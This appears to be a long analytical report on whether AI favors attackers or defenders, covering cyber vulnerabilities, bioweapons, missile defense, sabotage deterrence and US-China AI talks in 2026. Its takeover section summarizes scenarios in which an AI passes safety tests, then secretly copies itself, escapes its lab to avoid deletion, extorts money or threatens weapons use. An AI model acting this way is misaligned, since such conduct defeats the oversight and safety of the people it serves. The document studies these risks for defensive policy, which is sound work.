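METR found that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. By this arithmetic, an attacker whose model is six and a half months behind can rely on it for tasks of about 8 hours. That is a real disadvantage, but 8 hours of skilled work may be enough to break into a poorly protected hospital's network.

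When AI progresses faster, a defender's lead of the same number of months contains more doublings. This helps when one AI directly opposes another, as when a defender's model looks for flaws that an attacker's model could find next year. It doesn't help a water company that needs a year to replace its control software, because a six-month lead gives the company only six months, however many times AI doubles in that period.

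### What defenders can do with the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an *adaptation buffer*, the time between learning that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. She stresses that the danger lies in fixed abilities, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so permanent restrictions would become more intrusive and less effective over time.

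Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases of models with new dangerous abilities, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting those abilities earlier. Suppose a company forecasts a hacking skill three months before its best model has it, and open-weight models acquire the skill six months after that, so defenders have nine months to prepare. A browser company that ships monthly updates can probably protect its users in time, but a hospital that needs 18 months to replace the software on its scanners will be exposed for nine months.

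Long delays are common even when everyone has been warned. One of Barak's examples is MD5, a method of computing short digital fingerprints for files. Researchers knew about its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Few buffers will last that long, so Toner wants governments to start large projects during the buffer, such as helping infrastructure companies rework their security and stockpiling protective equipment, and many of these projects need no AI.

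The buffer can also shrink without warning. A new technique might make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Anyone who steals a leading model's weights gets that model with no lag. And attackers can learn from defenders' fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how an open model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

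Toner rightly limits her argument to misuse. A rogue AI might be a leading company's newest model, not yet released to the public. The lag between closed and open models would not help defenders then, because the attacker would have the head start. Outside defenders would be working with older models, and the company's other AI systems might be copies of the one that escaped.

### Who has more AI?

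The evidence that defenders will have more AI is weaker than the evidence that they will have it earlier. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites, not the two countries' total capacity. The gap supports the claim that defenders have more AI if the United States is defending against Chinese cyberattacks, but counts against it if China is defending against American ones.

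The best open-weight model is Chinese and only about three months behind, so the gap in computing power has not produced a long lag in quality. Computing power may matter more for the number of copies a country can run at once. In the flaw-finding model, the number of copies makes the difference between equal effort and five times the effort. But that model counts only effort spent on finding and fixing flaws, so well-behaved AI systems that do other work, such as writing advertisements, add nothing to defense.

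Defenders can have more AI in total and still have weak spots. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that computer networks favor defense and nine that they favor attack. One argument for defense is that defenders outnumber attackers. Lohn also notes that small organizations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented people, and that their systems can still carry substantial risk. He concludes that AI will help defenders in some respects and attackers in others, and that no single answer covers the whole field.

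### What would settle the matter

For software, researchers could estimate whether giving both sides more AI would now help attackers or defenders. They would collect vulnerabilities that attackers have used or stockpiled and check what share the defenders had already found and patched. In the flaw-finding model with equal effort, a share of 10 percent means that more AI on both sides will help attackers before it helps defenders, while a share of 95 percent means that it will help defenders from now on. The limited evidence Garfinkel and Dafoe had in 2019 suggested that attackers and defenders rarely found the same flaws, so more AI would have helped attackers first. If the share has since risen sharply, the optimists have a much better case. Early-access programs such as Project Glasswing should provide some of the data.

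It would also help to compare the lag with how long repair takes, separately for each dangerous ability and each kind of target. The lag should come from private tests, and the repair time should run until nearly all the hospitals or power plants in question have the fix, because an average would hide the slowest. If repair takes longer than the lag plus any advance warning, those targets will be exposed, however much AI the defenders have. Companies and governments could also publish how much of their computing power they use for protection, since Barak's argument depends on that share and there is no good public figure for it. There are many threats, and even good results would cover only the ones someone had measured.

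## The case that defense must hold everywhere and attack need succeed only once

A threat that nobody has measured matters most if a single failure could be irreversible. If defenders secured every bank and power grid but nobody had prepared for an engineered virus that kills billions, their success with software would save very few people. Skeptics of defensive AI expect gaps like this, and an attacker may need to find only one.

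### One lost domain

Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) make this case in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity. They ask whether AI systems that obey their operators could stop an AI capable of taking over the world.

Otto and SammyDMartin describe a slow takeover and a fast one. In the slow version, people put an AI to work throughout the economy, and perhaps in the army, without noticing that it has aims of its own. It gains control of factories and robots, then strikes suddenly, for example with biological weapons. In the fast version, an AI escapes from its developer's laboratory and attacks by exploiting existing weaknesses. It might cause blackouts, extort money and pay people to do physical work. Such an AI could be superhuman at hacking but a mediocre strategist,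 with little chance of winning. They think it might attack anyway, because an AI whose developers are about to delete it has little to lose, and because it might overestimate its chances. Defenders would have years to notice something wrong in the slow version, but in the fast one they would have to rely on the defenses already in place.

The proposed defense has three parts. One protects particular domains, such as software, biology and physical infrastructure. Another tests AI systems for hidden goals before release and monitors them afterward. The third gives officials AI tools for forecasting, managing crises and negotiating. In a fictional example, a logistics AI passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself into other systems. Network monitors detect unusual traffic between its servers and some warehouse controls, another monitor detects its heavy use of computing power, and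 people isolate it in time. The story illustrates how later layers could make up for a failed one, but it isn't evidence that they would.

These layers help only if an attack has to pass through several of them. Otto and SammyDMartin's "single domain theorem" holds that the whole defense fails if attackers can win in one domain and winning there is enough to take over. In their example, an AI escapes from training, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. Defenses in other domains, such as good vaccines, would not stop this attack.

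The theorem is true almost by definition, so the dispute is about whether any domain meets its condition. Otto and SammyDMartin think an extremely deadly bioweapon plausibly meets it. They judge that biology strongly favors attackers and software moderately favors them, though they call these estimates speculative. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American program to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles, as a historical example. Despite large investments, engineers could not build a shield that stopped every missile, and a few nuclear warheads are enough to destroy several cities.

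High reliability in each domain can still leave a large overall risk. Suppose there are five domains in which a single defeat would be catastrophic, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of holding each one for the next decade. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of holding all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance of catastrophe. To cut that to 5 percent, defenders would need a 99 percent chance of holding each domain.

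Nobody knows how many such domains there will be. If there are ten instead of five, the chance that defense holds in all of them falls to 60 percent. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* adds that AI far smarter than people may invent weapons nobody can predict or prepare for. The campaign group concludes that people should not build such AI.

### Attackers who ignore the law

A defending AI that obeys its operators must obey the law, as they do, while a rogue AI can empty bank accounts, take over other people's servers and blackmail their owners. Otto and SammyDMartin consider five legal forms a defending AI could take. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but do little outside them. An AI police force can act only after someone breaks a law, and only on its own territory. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but risks starting a war. An AI that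 runs a whole state has the widest powers, but its loyalty also matters most.

Suppose a rogue AI uses stolen money to rent servers in three countries and runs a copy of itself in each. A security company might find all three copies within an hour but have no right to interfere with them. Even if every police force were willing to help, they might have no legal grounds to stop an AI that gained power purely by persuading people, because it might never commit a crime. An AI's owner might also want it to take over, and would then refuse permission to shut it down.

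The law also helps defenders, who can raise money openly, hire staff and call on the authorities. Lohn lists attackers' illegitimacy as an advantage for defense in computer security, and notes that governments might let companies strike back if AI attacks became bad enough. Otto and SammyDMartin accept that looser rules would help but warn that such rules could themselves be dangerous. The law probably hinders defenders most when an attack takes hours and crosses borders, since getting permission to act in another country can take weeks.

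The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes addressed this problem in a 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?* gives a short version of his reasoning, in response to the claim that good AGIs will stop bad ones. Byrnes argues that there may be no good AGIs for a while if nobody has learned to control an AGI's motives. Even if there are, an out-of-control AGI has more options, because it can steal, lie, and cause wars or blackouts, and it does not have to wait for people with different beliefs and goals to agree on a plan.

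Byrnes also doubts that superior numbers are much protection, because people may not know they are in a fight. Stalin would have lost a battle against all other Russians combined, yet he ruled them. When Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán, the local population outnumbered his men 5,000 to one, but he still ended up in control. This is a problem for Barak's view that safety depends on relative power, since defenders who do not know they are under attack will not use their computing power to stop it.

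But unlike a suicidal terrorist, an early AGI would be constrained by its need for people to run power stations and make chips. Killing everyone would destroy it as well. Byrnes expects this dependence to last years rather than decades, and thinks an AGI might secure its position in the meantime. He supports better defenses against pandemics and nuclear war, but objects to relying on them instead of learning to control AGI.

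### Too many possible attackers

Human attackers could be just as hard to stop if a weapon became easy enough to make. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. A science student could then have destroyed a city, and nobody could have rid the world of glass and batteries.

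According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. Devastation here means at least 15 percent of people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Three features of today's world create the danger: states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

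Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is in this last group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Even a large reduction in their number might not prevent devastation. Suppose there are 10,000 potential attackers, and the number of successful attacks needed to devastate civilization is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if more than 5,000 successful attacks are needed, which has a probability of about 7.5 percent. A defense that stops 99 percent of the original 10,000 attackers leaves 100 successful attacks, which is still enough in half of all cases.

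Developing protective technology first can therefore buy time, but Bostrom doubts that it is enough where destruction stays easier than protection. His general solution is far stronger global governance and close surveillance of everyone. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worries that policies designed around extreme, unlikely cases will be bad.

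A defense can also be possible in principle but still out of reach. If astronomers had spotted an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825, nobody could have deflected it within a few years, although a richer and more advanced civilization might have. So even if Barak is right that an attacker's advantage is finite, it may be more than the world can match, and a defense that takes twenty years to build may come too late. If AI produces many dangerous technologies within a few years, defenders will also need enough time and resources to counter them all at once.

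### An attack is a chain too

Attackers also have to get many things right. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to acquire a pathogen, grow it, keep it alive and release it, without a supplier or an accomplice alerting the police. If an attack takes ten steps, and defenders have an independent 20 percent chance of detecting it at each one, it has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of going undetected. So even weak detection at each step can stop nearly nine attacks in ten, if defenders act on what they detect.

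This is consistent with the calculation about five domains. An attacker needs only one successful attack, but every step of that attack has to work. If each domain faces one ten-step attack and defenders have a 26 percent chance of detecting it at each step, they have a 95 percent chance of stopping the attack in any one domain and a 77 percent chance of stopping all five.

Which calculation is the better guide depends partly on whether the outcomes are independent, and this matters far more for the steps than for the domains. If all five domains always held or fell together, the chance of holding them all would rise only from 77 to 95 percent. But if an attacker who evades the first check always evades the other nine, the chance of going undetected rises from 11 to 80 percent. That could happen if the attacker has bribed the head of security, or if copies of the same AI model do all the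 monitoring.

### What tests of AI hackers show

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that multiplying the estimated success rates for each phase of a cyberattack can be misleading. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, since replaced by newer models, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares this 60 percent success rate with the 8.4 percent found by multiplying the estimates for each phase of such an attack. The paper does not explain the sevenfold difference. The estimates may have been too low, or an attacker that is good at one phase may tend to be good at the rest.

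AISI's test measures an attacker's skill but not its stealth. The networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A defender can greatly reduce an attacker's success. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack simulated networks with and without an AI defender. Attackers' success rates ranged from 41 to 100 percent without a defender and from 0 to 55 percent with one. In a military scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one.

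Detection alone was not enough, though. In a business scenario, a small defending model detected the intruder ten times faster than a leading model. But it failed to replace the network's login credentials and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that leading AI systems still struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and that they left warning signs when they faced defenses.

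To estimate the real odds, researchers would need to record at which step defenders notice an attack, whether attackers who pass one check are more likely to pass the next, and how often a warning leads to effective action. They would also need to count the steps correctly. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes that attackers may skip stages or jump back and forth between them. With the same 20 percent chance of detection at each step, an attack that needs three steps instead of ten has a 51 percent chance of going undetected.

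### Repeated attempts

An attacker with an 11 percent chance of success per attempt will probably fail on a single try but succeed at least once in twenty. The table gives the chance that at least one ten-step attack goes undetected, assuming that every step and every attempt is independent.

| Detection chance at each step | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
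| 10% | 35% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 11% | 68% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 62% |

Defenders can offset an increase in attacks by adding layers of defense. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance of at least one breach as 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ, where *p* is the chance that a single defense fails, *n* is the number of defenses and *N* is the number of attacks. With ten defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attacks have only about a 0.1 percent chance of causing a breach. Seventeen more defenses of the same quality would offset a millionfold increase in attacks. But the defenses must fail independently, and 27 of them may make it hard for an organization such as a hospital to do its work.

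Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so they do not have to break the same defense twice. Suppose there are 15 defenses, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and defenders have a 5 percent chance of catching the attacker at each attempt. The chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through is under 5 percent. If the detection rate fell to 1 percent, each attacker would have about a 6 percent chance, and some would almost certainly succeed. The calculation assumes that defenders who catch an attacker repair everything that attacker had broken.

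How many attempts an attacker gets depends on what they lose by failing. A terrorist caught growing a pathogen goes to prison, while a hacker abroad may lose only a rented server. Arrest records and investigations of computer break-ins could show how often attackers return after failing and how much defenders learn from each attempt.

### Losses people can recover from

The 23 percent figure applies only if losing any one domain is final. If a city can restore its power within two days, losing the grid is serious but temporary, and defenders can recover from it more than once. Lohn lists backups, manual controls and paper ballots as ways to limit the damage from a cyberattack. AI could weaken this protection if it replaces the people who know how to run equipment by hand. Regular drills in which a utility switches off its control software would show whether its staff can still work without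 it.

Biology is the most plausible candidate for a domain where a single failure of defense could be fatal to civilization, because people, unlike computer systems, cannot be restored from a backup. A contagious pathogen also spreads by itself after one release, whereas a hacker trying to cause a worldwide blackout has to break into many different systems and keep them from recovering. Even a successful release need not be fatal to civilization if people detect the outbreak early and can avoid inhaling the pathogen.

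## The case that stronger defenses do not by themselves prevent war

Early detection and masks could limit the harm from a biological attack, but the government that ordered it would still have its reasons for fighting and could turn to other weapons. Some scholars of international relations therefore think peace depends more on politics than on technology. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945. Their relationship has since changed, so neither now fears an invasion by the other, even though weapons are far more destructive and no army guards the border.

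*You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* (2026), an essay from the blog The Course Correct, says of AI and biotechnology: "Peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation." The essay accepts that some defensive technologies are very promising but objects to relying mainly on them while neglecting alliances and the institutions that investigate threats.

### The security dilemma

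Suppose a state that fears invasion doubles its number of tanks. Its neighbor can count the tanks but cannot be sure what they are for, so it buys more tanks too, and the first state ends up no safer. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to arm. This cycle can end in a war that neither government wanted.

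The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that the danger depends on whether defense has the advantage over attack and whether defensive arms can be told apart from offensive ones. If defense has the advantage, a state can have enough forces to be safe without having enough to threaten its neighbors. The second variable matters because a government that builds a fortress, which cannot cross a border, does not alarm its neighbors, whereas tanks can repel an invasion or carry one out. Together the two variables give four cases.

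| | Rivals can tell defensive arms from offensive ones | Rivals cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Defense has the advantage | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone. This is the safest case. | States alarm one another, but modest forces are enough for safety. |
| Attack has the advantage | Aggressors may win, but their choice of arms gives others a warning. | Even peaceful states must prepare to attack. This is the most dangerous case. |

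Many weapons can be used for both defense and attack. In October 1973 Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles to shield the troops it sent across the Suez Canal to attack Israeli positions. AI makes defensive and offensive uses harder to tell apart. Satellite images can show a data center's power supply and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are being used to design vaccines or plan cyberattacks.

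Governments also act on what they believe the balance between offense and defense to be, and they may be wrong. Before the First World War, many leaders thought that new technology would make wars quick and decisive, so they adopted offensive plans. Historians call this the "cult of the offensive." The Course Correct describes a "cult of the defensive" today, in which people expect innovation to make attacks with AI or biological weapons so costly that little else is needed.

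### Several balances at once

A technology has no single balance between attack and defense, because the balance depends on who attacks whom and for what. The Course Correct illustrates this with two imaginary rivals, Countryland and Nationplace.

Countryland wants half of Nationplace's territory. Nationplace is mountainous, so the attack would cost three times as much as the defense, a balance of 3:1. Nationplace might also attack Countryland, which lies on an open plain. Nationplace has built its army for offense, so this attack would cost only a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend to stop it, a balance of 1:6. The essay multiplies the two to get what it calls the *compound offense-defense balance*:

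3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2.

The result is below 1, so the pair as a whole favors attack, even though one of its two balances strongly favors defense. For example, if attack and defense would each cost Nationplace $1 billion, Countryland can attack for $3 billion or defend itself for $6 billion, so even a government that wants only safety may be tempted to strike first.

The ratios alone do not establish the essay's conclusion that both countries have an incentive to attack. If Nationplace's attack costs $2 billion and Countryland's defense against it costs $12 billion, the ratios are still 3:1 and 1:6, but Nationplace can defend itself for half of what attacking would cost. When the product of the two ratios is below 1, attack must be cheaper than defense for at least one side, but not necessarily for both. The ratios also leave out motive. Many states could cheaply invade a weak neighbor but don't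 want to.

Improving one balance can worsen another. In the essay's example, Countryland builds walls on all its borders, which raises its balance against Nationplace's attack from 1:6 to 1:1 and the compound balance between the two countries from 1:2 to 3:1. But a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled a contagious pathogen, which it has never used against Countryland for fear of infecting its own people. The walls make it less likely that the disease will spread back to them. If the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50, the geometric mean of the two pairs is √(3 × 1/50), or about 1:4, so the system as a whole favors attack.

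The essay leaves open how best to combine balances, and averaging them may be wrong if a single war could be catastrophic. The story is also contrived, since real walls rarely keep a contagious disease in one country. Still, the fear of infecting its own population gives a country a real reason not to use one as a weapon, and some defenses could remove that reason.

### Missile defense as a historical test

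Missile defense is the closest historical test of these ideas, because interceptors seem about as purely defensive as weapons can be. In 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries should limit their missile defenses. By McNamara's account, Kosygin answered angrily that defense is moral and offense is immoral.

A hypothetical example illustrates McNamara's worry. Suppose two states have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one builds 100 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting its target. If the rival launches a surprise attack with all its warheads, the interceptors stop about 80 and 920 get through, so the shield is nearly useless. But if the state with the shield strikes first and destroys 95 percent of the rival's warheads, the rival has only 50 left to fire back. With two interceptors aimed at each,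 a warhead has a 4 percent chance of getting through, so about two arrive.

The shield therefore helps most as part of an attack. The rival can respond by building more warheads or by preparing to launch at the first warning, which might be false. Thick concrete around missile silos is also defensive, but many strategists thought it made war less likely, because it protected a state's ability to retaliate and so gave its rival less to gain from striking first.

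The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty deliberately left both populations exposed by letting each side defend only two sites, its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 amendment cut this to one site. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States defended a missile field in North Dakota until 1976, when it shut the system down. The treaty did not end the arms race, and over the next decade both countries added thousands of warheads, largely by putting several on each missile.

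The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the treaty, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and the next day Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. But the rapid buildup that some critics had predicted did not follow. The two countries had just signed a treaty to cut their deployed warheads, and in 2010 they agreed on a limit of 1,550 each.

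In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a hypersonic glider, as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 250 nuclear warheads in the early 2010s to about 600 in 2025. American missile defense is likely one of several reasons for that growth.

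This record supports the claim that rivals respond to defenses, but not the claim that every defense sets off an arms race. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect its territory from long-range missiles, far too few to stop a full Russian attack. Such a small shield gave Russia little reason for an immediate buildup. Russia may have developed its new weapons in case the shield grows, and it might have built some of them anyway.

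### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* applies the logic of the ABM Treaty to AI. The first state to get superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it controls the system, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, so any government that races for superintelligence should expect sabotage. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

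Sabotage could escalate in steps. A government would begin with espionage and might then secretly corrupt a model's training data. If that failed, it could openly hack a data center's cooling system or power plant, then fire missiles at the buildings. The paper describes such attacks as hard to prevent. No one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars.

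In this scheme, a perfect defense would be dangerous. A state whose data centers nobody could hack or bomb would be free to race for superintelligence, much as a state with a perfect missile shield could attack without fear of retaliation. The paper warns that even rumors of such protection could alarm rivals, and it suggests that states reach formal understandings not to fortify data centers.

This conflicts with one of the main hopes for defensive AI, that it will find and fix software flaws. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a *zero-day* (a vulnerability the software's maker does not yet know about) in an iPhone or the messaging app Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies' projects. Fixing such flaws makes hospitals and banks safer, but it also makes espionage and quiet sabotage harder, while missiles work as well as before. A defense against hacking but not missiles could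 therefore be worse than no defense, because a government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence might have to choose between bombing a data center and doing nothing.

The paper also calls for AI companies to keep terrorists from stealing their models. To satisfy both aims, a company's security would have to stop terrorists but not an intelligence service. Many companies' security may be roughly at that level now, but it would be hard to keep it there on purpose, because a tool that finds the flaws terrorists would use may also find the ones an intelligence service is holding in reserve.

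Critics of the scheme reply that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, in which case better security would take away little deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an unmistakable attack, but deterrence by sabotage requires a government to act first, on its guess about what a rival's computers are doing. That guess could easily be wrong. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners and found no agreement on whether a loss of control over AI would be visible before it mattered. If the people closest to a project might miss the danger, foreign spies could miss it too, or sabotage a harmless project.

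Sabotage may also delay a project without ending it. The paper's own example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. Iran repaired the damage and later enriched far more uranium. A company that loses a training run to hackers can likewise start again, perhaps in several smaller data centers that are harder to find.

An attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centers could also start the war it was meant to prevent. To reduce this risk, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of AI project, and that companies build large data centers far from cities. Inspections could also show which centers only run consumer services, if verification technology can do this without exposing secrets. These measures would help, but they amount to a negotiated arrangement between rivals. Although the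 paper presents mutual sabotage as a standoff that arises without lengthy treaty negotiations, keeping it stable would probably require some negotiation.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Negotiations between the two leading AI powers made some progress in 2026. After talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in May, both governments spoke of building a relationship of "strategic stability." In nuclear strategy, the term usually means neither side would gain by striking first. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that China's use of the phrase has as much to do with politics and economics as with the military balance.

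During Xi's visit to Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence," but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, used "AI" in its account, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Xinhua also reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

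An incident channel between the United States and China could matter a great deal if neither government was behind an attack. Suppose an AI escaped from an American laboratory and shut down part of China's power grid. Chinese leaders might assume that Washington had ordered the attack. An early call from Washington could prevent retaliation, provided they believed it. But *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

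The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterward he announced a bigger result, an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions."

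China's version was vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control at all times, but it did not mention an agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the meeting.

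Even a clear rule of this kind would address only part of the security dilemma. A person who must approve strikes could keep a false alarm from starting a fight between two automated systems. But both countries could keep building the same weapons, and a software update could remove the need for that approval within minutes. The person may also depend on AI for the facts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that US policy keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions, while AI is spreading into the systems that detect attacks and advise commanders.

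In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defense against dangerous Chinese AI models was American laboratories keeping their technological lead. That week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said the competition would not affect the military agreement. But a lead that makes Americans feel safe gives China a reason to catch up, which is a typical security dilemma.

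### Measures that protect without threatening

Advocates of defensive technology can answer that many of their proposals differ from missile shields. Vaccines and repaired web browsers, for example, do not give anyone a means of attack. Such measures belong in the safest of Jervis's four cases, where defense has the advantage and everyone can recognize it as defense. There is hardly any security dilemma in defending against a lone terrorist, and The Course Correct agrees that the defender is clear in that case.

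Between states, a vaccine is reassuring only if both sides have it. Suppose a contagious pathogen would kill 20 percent of both the attacker's and the victim's populations, and a vaccine cuts deaths by 95 percent. If only the attacker has the vaccine, it loses 1 percent of its people while the victim loses 20 percent, so a weapon that would have been suicidal becomes usable. If both countries have the vaccine, each loses 1 percent and the weapon achieves little. A secret national stockpile could therefore look like preparation for an attack. A government can avoid this by publishing the vaccine's design and helping others produce it.

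Repaired software is easier to share. When programmers fix a flaw in Linux, the operating system on a large share of the world's servers, Chinese and American companies can install the same update. The search for flaws is less reassuring to rivals, who see the fixes a government publishes but not the flaws it may keep for attacks. They will worry more if their own companies cannot use the best tools for finding flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

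Shared protection thus answers much of the objection for pathogens and ordinary software. It helps much less with drones and missiles, because defenses against them can also support an attack, or with data centers, because securing one state's data centers alarms its rival. It also does not resolve the disputes that states fight over, such as the status of Taiwan.

However, some protections for weapons themselves can make both sides safer. A government that trusts its warning systems to withstand hackers has less reason to fire early in a crisis, which makes its rival safer too. In the early 1960s, the United States publicized the idea behind one such protection, its new coded locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them too.

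## Whether AI finds and fixes software flaws before attackers use them

A software fix protects everyone who installs it, in any country, but it comes too late for anyone an attacker has already robbed. Defenders therefore have to find and fix a flaw before attackers use it. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but it has helped less with the work that follows, such as confirming that a flaw is real and getting a busy programmer to fix it.

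### The life of a vulnerability

Suppose a program that reads smart cards sets aside 32 bytes of memory for a card's label, then copies in whatever label the card supplies. A longer label spills into the neighboring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully may be able to make the computer run their own instructions. Programmers call this a memory-safety flaw, and it can go unnoticed for decades.

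Finding a software flaw used to take a skilled person weeks. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk (2026) describes how a leading model does it now. The model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests the guess, and writes a report with an *exploit*, a working attack that uses the flaw. This method suits memory-safety flaws because a crash confirms the guess with almost no extra work. A missing check on who may delete a file is harder to confirm automatically, because the program doesn't crash and the searcher has to know what the program was meant to do.

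Someone then checks the report by reproducing the problem, judging how much damage an attacker could do, and looking for earlier reports of the same flaw. People still do much of this work. If the flaw is real, the finder privately tells the program's *maintainers*, the people responsible for its code. By convention, the finder then waits 90 days before publishing details. If a patch comes out within that time, the finder instead publishes about 45 days after the patch.

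The maintainers write, test and release the patch. Models can also draft patches, but people need to review them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can add new security problems.

Most published flaws get an entry in an international list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Users learn from an entry that they need to update, but attackers also learn where to look. Attackers may not need the entry. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from the clues an open-source project leaves in public, so maintainers can rely less on secrecy and have to release fixes faster. The *patch gap* is the time from a flaw's discovery until someone installs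 the fix on the machines that need it.

AI could already find and fix some software flaws in 2025. That August, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the finalists' AI systems found 77 percent of them and patched 61 percent. But the contest left out the slow parts of this work, since the organizers already knew the planted flaws were real and no maintainer had to accept the patches.

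### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview became skilled at hacking as its reasoning about code improved, although Anthropic did not train it to hack. Anthropic thought no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public, so on April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected defenders instead.

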